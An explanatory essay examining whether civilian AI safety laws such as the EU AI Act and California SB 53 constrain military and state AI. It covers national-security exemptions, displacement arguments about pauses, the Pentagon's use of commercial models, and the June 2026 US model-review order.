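# Whether civilian AI safety rules can constrain military and state AI development

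## Civilian AI safety rules and the state's own AI

A civilian AI safety rule is a law, standard or company commitment that aims to reduce harm from AI and applies mainly to commercial developers and their customers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has counted more than 930 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions since 2019, according to Deborah Cheverton's survey for the Atlantic Council, *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. Few of them apply to armed forces or intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence. China regulates private companies that offer AI to the public but not the government's own use, while the United States and Britain have separate frameworks for their defence and intelligence bodies.

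State AI is AI that a government builds, commissions or uses for defence, intelligence, policing or surveillance. Military AI is the part that armed forces use, for anything from logistics to targeting. Much of it now comes from the companies that civilian rules address. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The department added two more commercial products to the portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Its classified systems also run commercial frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

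Critics of civilian rules say that national-security exemptions, which exclude military and security activity from a law, leave the most dangerous AI unconstrained. Some add that the rules push AI work from regulated companies into exempt state programmes. Others reply that the rules affect states anyway, because states buy the same models, chips and expertise that the rules govern. A third group would prefer separate rules for armed forces, which international humanitarian law already requires to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

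### What civilian rules demand

The AI Act is a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by the harm a particular use could do, bans a short list of practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity, and register it in a public database. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have yet to start because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

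*California SB 53* (2025) regulates the developers of AI models instead of finished products. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a new model, these companies must publish a report on its intended uses, the general restrictions on its use and the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers have 15 days to report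 a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The same law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a company safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already had such frameworks, but it considered their reporting uneven. In a framework, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, says how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards for models that have them. The framework must now also cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models within the company. California lets each company choose its own danger thresholds.

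A developer's usage policy limits what customers may do with its model. Vincent reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought contract terms barring the Pentagon from using them for certain kinds of mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Pentagon refused. Government customers may prefer an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets them use a model for anything the law permits.

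Most of the world's AI rules have less legal force than these examples suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions other than the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

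### Four kinds of state AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is hard to apply. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites the criticism that a similar US definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The paper also describes loitering munitions, which are drones that crash into their targets and can switch between human approval and automatic attack depending on the mission. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, has been widely used in Ukraine.

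In a decision-support system, software proposes targets or actions and a person formally decides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender among those already in service. The person may exercise less judgment than the formal process suggests, since commanders can defer to faulty advice. General-purpose models are already part of this work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

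Mass surveillance is the monitoring of whole populations or crowds rather than particular suspects. AI makes it cheaper because software can match faces or read messages in numbers that no staff of analysts could handle. The law that applies can depend on which agency is watching and why. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), police may use live face recognition in a public place only within narrow exceptions to the AI Act's ban. An intelligence agency that uses the same software to gather intelligence falls outside the Act.

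A government can also develop its own frontier model. There is little public evidence that governments are doing so, and companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading models. China's People's Liberation Army has demonstrated ChatBIT, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues group with command and targeting systems, but a demonstration is little evidence of whether the model comes near the frontier. Government editions of commercial models are more visible. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes two, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

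### Development, purchase and use

A state's AI passes through up to three stages: someone develops it, the state may buy it, and officials or soldiers use it. A rule can apply to one stage but not the others.

The AI Act mostly applies once a system reaches the market or enters service. It exempts earlier research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions. California's law applies earlier, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither law would do much to constrain a defence ministry that trained a model for itself, because the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes and a ministry is unlikely to meet California's revenue test.

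A public body that builds its own AI can still be bound by European law. The European Commission gives the example of an authority that builds software to predict fraud in household allowances. When the authority puts the system into service, it takes on the duties of a provider, as a company would.

Rules on use bind the user regardless of the seller's terms. An employer who uses emotion-recognition software on staff for anything other than medical or safety reasons breaks the AI Act's ban, even if the supplier's terms don't cover such use. Prohibitions on use are also the most common kind, outnumbering prohibitions on capability by nearly four to one in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. This matters for state AI because exempting the user removes the whole prohibition, whereas a limit on capability would still apply to the model before the state acquired it.

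### How a rule could reach a state

Lawmakers can bind the state directly. The AI Act, for example, imposes duties on police forces and EU agencies such as Frontex, the border agency, when they use AI.

Civilian AI safety rules can bind the supplier instead of the state, as California does. The state then receives a tested and documented model but has no duties itself. How much this constrains the state depends on whether the supplier's duties change the model or only add paperwork.

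A contract term applies to the state as a customer. It can be far more specific than a statute, but the state must agree to it, and a large customer may be able to buy elsewhere.

The model's built-in behaviour offers a more technical way to constrain state use. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Schwab and colleagues note that systems built on a model inherit its capabilities. A trained refusal could therefore restrain an official who has never read the usage policy. But the developer can remove that refusal, or train a special edition differently for a military customer.

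States can also bind one another by treaty, but they must agree on what the treaty covers and be able to verify that each party complies. Talks at the United Nations have struggled with the first requirement. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon would cover only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that this definition leaves out most weapons now in use or close to it.

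Finally, a government can control the specialised chips that supply compute, and export controls on AI hardware already exist. These controls can slow every stage of AI work in the country they target, including secret military work that no regulator could inspect. But the armed forces of the government that imposes them keep their access to chips.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a large Californian developer sells the same general-purpose model to three customers in one EU country: a hospital, a border police force and an air force. The table shows how each kind of civilian rule would apply once the postponed European duties take effect.

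| Kind of rule | Hospital | Border police | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-safety law | Full duties if the model forms part of a medical device that counts as high-risk | Full duties for some tasks, few for others | No duties for military use |
| Developer transparency law | Binds the developer | Binds the developer | Binds the developer |
| Company safety framework | Covers the model | Covers the model | Covers the model |
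| Usage policy | Standard terms likely | Standard or negotiated terms | Negotiated terms likely |

If the hospital's staff use the model to draft letters, the high-risk duties are unlikely to apply. If a manufacturer builds it into a diagnostic device that needs outside approval, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment that the device must already pass under medical-device law. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for complying, but under the European Union's amended text, the model's supplier must sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to do so.

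Under the AI Act, how heavily a border police system is regulated depends on its task. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of official guidance, classes as high-risk a system that scores travellers to decide whom guards should check further, live face recognition at crossing points, and surveillance towers that detect people and send out patrols. A system that translates an asylum interview, or summarises it neutrally for the file, is exempt from the high-risk duties unless it also judges whether the applicant is credible. The same force could therefore use one model for two tasks and face heavy regulation for one and very little for the other.

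The air force falls under the military exemption, so the AI Act puts no duties on its use of the model. But the model has both civilian and military uses, and the European Commission takes the view that a company offering such a dual-use system must make it comply with the Act. The air force would then be buying a product that civilian law had already shaped. A separate version sold only to armed forces would seem to fall outside the Act.

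California's duties apply to developers regardless of who the customer is, which makes them look like the steadier constraint, but they mostly require disclosure. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect US national security. A developer's report on a new model only has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so it would probably omit a limit negotiated privately with one air force. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, which would leave a further gap if that air force were American.

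Whether civilian rules count as a constraint in this example depends on which actor they constrain, at which stage (development, purchase or use), and compared with what alternative. The rules bind the company that supplies the air force. They may affect how the model was tested and what it refuses to do, while leaving the choice of targets to military law and the air force's own procedures. Compared with a market with no rules, even a published safety test is a gain. It may be a poor result compared with a binding military code, and a loss if the air force responds to the rules by turning to a less careful supplier or a secret programme of its own.

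## The case that civilian rules leave state AI unconstrained

Critics of civilian AI safety rules make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The omission argument is that safety advocates focused on hypothetical or commercial risks and neglected the systems that armed forces already use to find and kill people. The displacement argument is that strict limits on civilian developers would push researchers, chips and projects into state programmes that the limits do not cover. The second argument is much stronger and needs different evidence, because it implies that civilian rules make military AI more dangerous, rather than just failing to help with it.

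### The risks that safety advocates chose

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the omission argument in detail. It contends that debate about the misuse of general-purpose models has focused on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were adopting AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. It argues that these systems made error-prone predictions from personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll.

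In their account, the choice of risk also determined the rules. Someone who fears that a future model will design a pathogen will want to monitor the largest models and keep their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from people who might misuse them. The 2023 US executive order on AI accordingly required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model passed the general threshold in 2024, so the order did not require reports on the models that armed forces were already trying out.

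This objection is partly out of date. Developers have trained much larger models since 2024, and California's law, which uses the same figure, now applies to companies that supply the Pentagon. But no compute threshold will cover a small model built for one military task. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are not general-purpose models. A law on frontier models would not have covered them even if it had no military exemption.

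Khlaaf and colleagues also describe a link between civilian and military AI that compute thresholds don't cover. Developers train commercial models on personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and the same data can help an armed force identify and track people. An adversary may be able to extract some of it by querying the model, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want policymakers to address personal data in training sets and to extend restrictions on data sales to the models trained on that data. They also suggest that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models altogether. Much of this would regulate civilian developers, so they object more to the civilian rules that governments chose than to civilian rules in general.

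Some of their evidence was thin in 2024. Their evidence on general-purpose models in targeting came partly from sales material, such as a proposal that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield and an advertisement for software that writes targeting reports. They also quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. Their case is stronger now that the Pentagon uses such models in its targeting system, Maven.

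Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, observed in *AI and war* that democratic governments were announcing new AI safety offices and advisory boards almost every week but paying little attention to military guardrails. She asked for binding rules on military AI and gave the example of a drone strike on a person whom software had wrongly identified as a legitimate target. Bree Megivern wrote for the US think tank Defense Priorities that military AI was "the elephant in the room" at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where participants agreed to build a network of safety institutes. Megivern concluded that the participants' efforts would be ineffective unless they also regulated military AI.

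The gap in coverage leaves a serious problem unsolved, which is reason enough to want military rules, but it does not show that the safety institutes' other work is useless. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a commercial model has reduced a risk to the public, whether or not it has authority over any army.

### Whether the gap is still there

The Seoul meeting belonged to a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The first summit led to a recurring scientific report on AI safety. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left out autonomous weapons and other military applications on the ground that other forums covered them, and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the exclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the focus further, to risks that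 arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control and jobs, among others, but none on military use. Schaake was one of its senior advisers.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them. It assesses how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI without considering how their armed forces use it.

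The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and likewise limited both to the non-military domain. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no bloc of states objected strongly enough to force one.

These exclusions can reasonably be defended as a division of labour between civilian and military forums, but many of the military discussions have not moved beyond agreeing terms and identifying concerns. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers military AI from design to decommissioning and leaves out civilian AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe other military forums, including a series of summits on responsible military AI and talks on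 autonomous weapons that have gone on for more than a decade. At the end of 2025, the weapons talks had still not settled whether new rules were needed.

Khlaaf and colleagues also claim that the fixation on hypothetical weapons "occluded" a conversation about present military uses, which would mean that safety advocacy did some harm by using up attention. The timing gives this claim little support, because diplomatic interest in military AI grew from 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, and the SIPRI research institute in Stockholm links the recent interest in decision-support systems to reports from Gaza and Ukraine. Some safety researchers also addressed the subject. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns, in a section on a military AI arms race, that drone swarms could lower the barriers to large-scale violence and that leaders might start wars more easily if none of their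 own soldiers were at risk. The omission argument is therefore stronger against the summits, the official reports and the laws than against everyone who writes about AI safety.

### Safety methods that armed forces borrow

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until someone can show that it is reliable enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have weakened the standard for showing this, and that armed forces are adopting the weaker standard.

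Their standard of comparison is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a decision about how much risk people will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should stay below about one death per 10,000 people per year. Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for each part of a system. At the lowest of four common levels of reliability, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the highest it may fail no more than 0.01 percent of those times. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular environment.

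Khlaaf and Myers West find little of this in the safety frameworks of frontier developers. A company may promise to show that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but not define catastrophe or give a failure rate. Companies also tend to test what a model can do in general, whereas a military engineer needs to know how often a specific system will fail in the field. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and would learn little from testing "vehicles" in general. They fear that officials who see familiar terms such as "safety case" will assume that a model has passed the older, stricter kind of test.

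Khlaaf and Myers West argue that civilian safety practice makes military AI worse. Their account of how civilian and defence methods differ is persuasive, and it fits California's decision to leave danger thresholds to each company. Their evidence that this has harmed military standards is weaker. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to create an evaluation framework for general-purpose models. It chose capability tests over traditional defence methods, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit devoted to rapid experimentation. But Khlaaf and Myers West also say that fear of falling behind China drives the rush to adopt AI. That fear could have led the Pentagon to lower its standards even if no AI company had published a safety framework.

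### How limits on civilians could militarise AI

The displacement argument has mostly come up in debates about whether to pause AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If such an AI could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, as Bostrom assumes, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone were above about 97 percent. When he allows for safety research that lowers the danger over time, the best course in his models is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

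Bostrom then lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In one, the pause exempts national security, which pushes AI work from the civilian sector into the military. This could lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a higher risk of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent work on making AI do what its developers intend. Bostrom presents this as a plausible danger and does not estimate how likely it is.

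Other opponents of a pause expect that the researchers who care least about safety would be the first to leave for countries without a pause, or for illegal laboratories that rent computing power abroad. Their argument is mainly about foreign and underground projects, but a similar sorting of researchers could happen at home. If a civilian laboratory closed and its more cautious researchers declined military work, the state programme would end up with the less cautious ones.

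The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group associated with the internet-policy scholar Milton Mueller, describes a different route to militarisation, one that doesn't require anyone to move. It argues that warnings about dangerous AI encourage officials to treat it as a weapon, and it considers this militarisation the real risk. On 2 June 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models. Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Two days later, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The group cites encryption as a precedent, which the US government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep from civilians.

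This mechanism does at least exist in a real policy, whereas no country has tried a pause with exemptions. But the programme is voluntary, and access for a review does not by itself give an army a new weapon. The encryption case also ended better than the comparison suggests. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the US eventually relaxed its export controls on strong encryption after a long dispute.

### What displacement requires

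A civilian rule increases danger by displacement only if it stops some civilian work and a state takes up part of that work that it would not have done anyway. The work must also be so much more dangerous when a state does it that the shift outweighs the danger the rule prevented.

Few current rules stop much AI work, since a company that complies with the AI Act or California's law can generally continue. Displacement is a more serious objection to a moratorium or a cap on model size than to these rules.

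A state that wanted to take over the halted work would need a great deal of money. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies make these investments because they expect commercial customers, and under a pause the state would have to replace at least part of that demand. But it could give the existing company a classified contract instead of building its own laboratory, and the same staff would continue in the same data centre under the exemption. This seems the most likely form of displacement, and a regulator might struggle to detect it.

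In the closest real cases, work moved between companies, not into government. After its dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, the Pentagon turned to other companies' models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to disable them for every customer, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. Neither case is much evidence of what would happen under a general pause, when customers would have no rival company to turn to.

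It is also hard to know what a state would have done without the rule. Governments were expanding military AI before any pause, and a project that a defence ministry had already planned and funded does not count as displacement. A pause could still speed up such a project by making skilled staff and chips easier to get.

Whether state AI work is more dangerous than commercial work depends on the type of danger. Secrecy and the concentration of force make deliberate abuse more likely, and Bostrom refers to coups to make this point. Khlaaf and Myers West, however, consider established military safety standards stricter than AI companies' tests, so a defence programme that followed those standards might have fewer accidents than a commercial one. But they also present evidence that the Pentagon has not been following these standards for general-purpose models.

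### How much relocation would cancel the benefit

Suppose a rule stops C units of civilian AI work, each carrying one unit of risk. If a share f of that work moves to the state, where each unit is r times as risky, the rule removes C units of risk and adds f × r × C. Total risk therefore falls only if f is less than 1/r.

When state work is three times as risky per unit as the civilian work it replaces, the rule lowers total risk only if less than a third of the stopped work moves to state programs. The table shows the change in total risk for a rule that stops 100 units of civilian work. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how much work moves or the difference in risk.

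| Share that relocates | State work 1.5 times as risky | 3 times as risky | 5 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −85 | −70 | −50 |
| 30% | −55 | −10 | +50 |
| 50% | −25 | +50 | +150 |

A rule can also make the remaining civilian work safer, which can outweigh the added risk from work that moves to the state. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 units of civilian work, each carrying one unit of risk, a testing requirement causes developers to abandon 10 units and cuts the risk of the other 990 by 5 percent. Even if all 10 abandoned units move to a state programme that is three times as risky, total risk falls from 1,000 to about 970. If a moratorium instead stops all 1,000 units and the same state programme takes up 400 of them, total risk rises to 1,200. An argument against a moratorium that exempts the state therefore does not automatically apply to a duty to test models.

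The calculation leaves out two things that could matter more than its numbers. A single secret project that reached a dangerous capability first could account for most of the danger, so risk may not add up in units. The calculation also omits an effect in the other direction. Khlaaf and colleagues describe AI companies using military data to adapt their commercial models for armed forces. If civilian development stopped, there would be fewer new models to adapt, and some existing state work would slow down.

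### Pauses that bind governments

Many pause advocates would reject the exemption that Bostrom warns about. His leading example of a pause proposal, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Other proposals to limit large training runs also aim to be enforceable worldwide. Bostrom accepts that an international ban with effective verification might avoid the militarisation that a national pause could cause, although it would increase other risks, such as the risk that the ban never ends.

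Some advocates add that a pause with a military exemption is a failed pause, and so no argument against a successful one. This is fair as a matter of definition, but a legislator has to consider the version that is likely to pass, and exemptions tend to be added during negotiations. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the UN resolution was explicitly limited to non-military AI only in the third revision of the draft, after months of talks. That resolution was only meant to set up a panel and a dialogue. States would have far more reason to insist on an exemption from a rule that stopped them building something.

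Mueller's group doubts that states would accept a binding pause at all. It argued in *Telecommunications Policy* that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not want to open their most advanced technology to inspection. Even if inspectors caught a powerful state cheating, the others could not make it comply. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller treats AI as a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of computers and networks. On that view, a regulator that wanted to stop AI everywhere would have to monitor much of that system.

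If this is right, a global pause would fail, but more modest rules could still work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article also predicts that attempts to halt AI will fail, and concludes that governments should concentrate on controlling its most dangerous uses. Many of those uses are military, so a government that took this advice would still have to write the rules that Schaake and Khlaaf complain are missing.

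## The case that civilian rules reach the state through shared technology

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies buy frontier models from companies that also sell to hospitals and banks. If a rule changes how such a company builds and tests its models, it also changes what the state receives, even if the state is exempt. Defenders of civilian rules cite this effect when critics point to the exemptions.

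A frontier model costs so much to train that a developer usually trains one and adapts it for different customers. Suppose a law requires the developer to test whether a new model can help someone break into computer networks. The developer finds that it can, retrains the model to refuse more of these requests, and publishes a report on the result. It then prepares a government edition, the Pentagon installs that edition on its own network, and a contractor such as Palantir connects it to military software. An intelligence officer then uses a model that a civilian law helped to shape, although the law places no duties on the officer.

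The later steps can also undo the effect. The developer can leave the new refusals out of the government edition, and the contractor can connect the model to tools that the original tests didn't cover.

Spillover can also cross borders. Deborah Cheverton's study for the Atlantic Council compares the AI Act with the EU's data-protection law, which changed how companies outside Europe behaved because they wanted to keep selling in Europe. A developer that uses one testing procedure for all its customers could bring a European requirement into American military software. But companies sometimes offer different versions of a product in different markets instead. Apple withheld some AI features from European users, although it blamed an EU competition law, not the AI Act.

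### How much the Pentagon relies on commercial models

The Pentagon used to build more of its own generative AI. When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department used the technology, on what deputy undersecretary James Mazol called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. By September 2026, by Mazol's count, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the commercial models on GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use them almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another Pentagon official, possibly because Mazol's count was older.

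Much of this is office work, which matters less for the argument than intelligence and targeting. More than 100,000 people use the Maven system, according to Harper. Mazol said the department would spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. The research chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" for classified work. By September the department had moved about 90 percent of that work to other suppliers, but these were also commercial AI companies, so it depends on the industry more than on any one firm.

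These figures describe one country. A state that cannot buy or doesn't trust American models might rely on its own companies or on models that anyone can download. Civilian rules in California or Brussels would then have less effect on its armed forces.

### A warning to defence planners

Cheverton worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence for fifteen years before she wrote the Atlantic Council study, which came out in June 2025. She warns defence officials who assume that exemptions will shield them from civil regulation that the boundaries of those exemptions are "porous" at best. She sees this as a danger because civil rules could stop the United States and its allies from getting the full military benefit of AI. Her study therefore supports the spillover argument, although she writes from the defence side, which would prefer that argument to be wrong. The study is still advocacy, since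 she wrote it to persuade the defence community to take part in civilian debates, and an AI company, PrimerAI, sponsored it.

She describes three ways in which civil rules could affect defence. The first is by shaping the market that defence buys from. A few large companies dominate the most advanced general-purpose AI, so a change in competition law that broke one up would alter the military's choice of suppliers. Privacy and copyright law could limit the data available for training. Rules on general-purpose models could change what those models can do for every customer, including those exempt from the rules. Restrictions on police AI could raise the price of military surveillance tools, because a company that sells to both police forces and armies would have fewer customers to share its costs. Regulation could also change the skills available to defence if it affects which problems AI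 specialists want to work on.

Civilian rules can also reach the military through the courts. International humanitarian law governs what armed forces do with AI in operations, but outside operations they can face ordinary questions of criminal or contractual liability. Cheverton expects litigation over the AI Act's police provisions, such as those on criminal profiling and on face recognition in recorded footage. Police and security services increasingly use the same technology as armies, especially in counterterrorism. A judgment against a police force could therefore make a system legally risky for a developer that had also planned to sell it to the military.

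Civil rules could also add hidden costs and risks. Suppliers may pass the cost of compliance on to defence customers. Allied countries with different rules on moving data may find it harder to build a system together. Cheverton's most specific example is a public or government register of AI models. Lawmakers could easily exempt military models, but the register might still list the commercial or open-source models they are built on. A hostile state that got into the register would then learn something about the military systems.

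The study has few examples of this actually happening. It describes what regulation could do but does not identify a military programme that a civil AI rule changed. Several of its examples would also constrain armed forces without making anyone safer. A copyright ruling that deprived a developer of training data might delay a targeting system, or it might make the system less accurate. A spillover counts as a success for AI safety only if it reduces harm, and Cheverton is mostly concerned with cost, delay and access.

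Her recommendations could also weaken the effect she describes. She wants defence officials to explain their needs while civil rules are still in draft. If they succeed, lawmakers may write rules that don't affect military suppliers.

### The warning about European military innovation

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a similar prediction about a single law in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*. The piece calls the Act's military exemption "easier said than done" because AI has both civilian and military uses, and predicts that the law will affect military innovation while systems are still in development.

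Suppose a small European company writes software that recognises vehicles in aerial images, and hopes to sell it to border police and an air force. If the police version counts as high-risk, the company must have it screened before sale and evaluated again during its life. The company can build both versions to the stricter standard, which gives the air force a more thoroughly tested product, probably later and at a higher price. It can also write a separate military version, which costs more, or drop one customer. CNAS worries about delay and lost products, while a defender of civilian rules would point to the better-tested software.

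Neither side can settle this with evidence yet, because the high-risk duties have not started. The effect would be smallest for established arms manufacturers that sell only to armed forces, since their products would be exempt.

### Standards that armed forces choose to adopt

Some civilian methods reach armed forces because the forces want them. Cheverton puts technical standards, risk-assessment tools and safety tools in the only group of civil initiatives that she thinks defence should support immediately. Shared standards would cost less to comply with, help allied systems work together, and let armed forces use solutions that civilians have already paid for. Military and civil aircraft may also have to share airspace, which gives an air force an interest in meeting a level of safety that civil operators will accept.

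The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It is voluntary, but a security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine said that voluntary NIST frameworks "gain teeth" once procurement officers, auditors and insurers start to expect them. A defence ministry can write such a standard into its contracts. A supplier would then have to show how it identified and handled the risks of its system, even though no statute required it.

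NATO offers a way to do the same across an alliance. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board set out to write a certification standard for responsible AI, and NATO's standardisation office could decide which civilian standards suit military use. NATO cannot enforce either, so its members' main incentive to comply is that equipment built to different standards may not work together.

A shared standard gives the military buyer better records and a common way to compare suppliers, but it does not define which missions are acceptable. Borrowing can also lower standards, as Khlaaf and Myers West fear, so whether it improves safety depends on whether the civilian or the military standard is stricter for the task.

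### The June 2026 order

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 gives a military intelligence agency a leading role in testing commercial models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a classified test to benchmark advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that conducts electronic espionage, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

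A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies for the 30-day review, and the two jointly choose which trusted partners get early access. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. It allows for conditions on confidentiality and on how the government uses a model during the review.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models for civilian testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning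 models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

For a developer that takes part, the order adds a government test and possibly a delay. The change is probably larger for the security agencies, which learn early what new models can do. The Congressional Research Service expects them to test models for both offensive and defensive cyber uses. A review could therefore help the government warn hospitals about a new kind of attack or plan such an attack itself. The benchmark does not measure how reliably a model identifies a military target, and the order does not limit how armed forces may use a model after the review.

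Outsiders have little means to judge the tests. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework itself is not classified, yet the government had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from the left and right called for its publication (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

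In October, Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have the necessary security clearances and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Their assessments would help catch mistakes, but the centres would still work for the government whose use of AI is in question.

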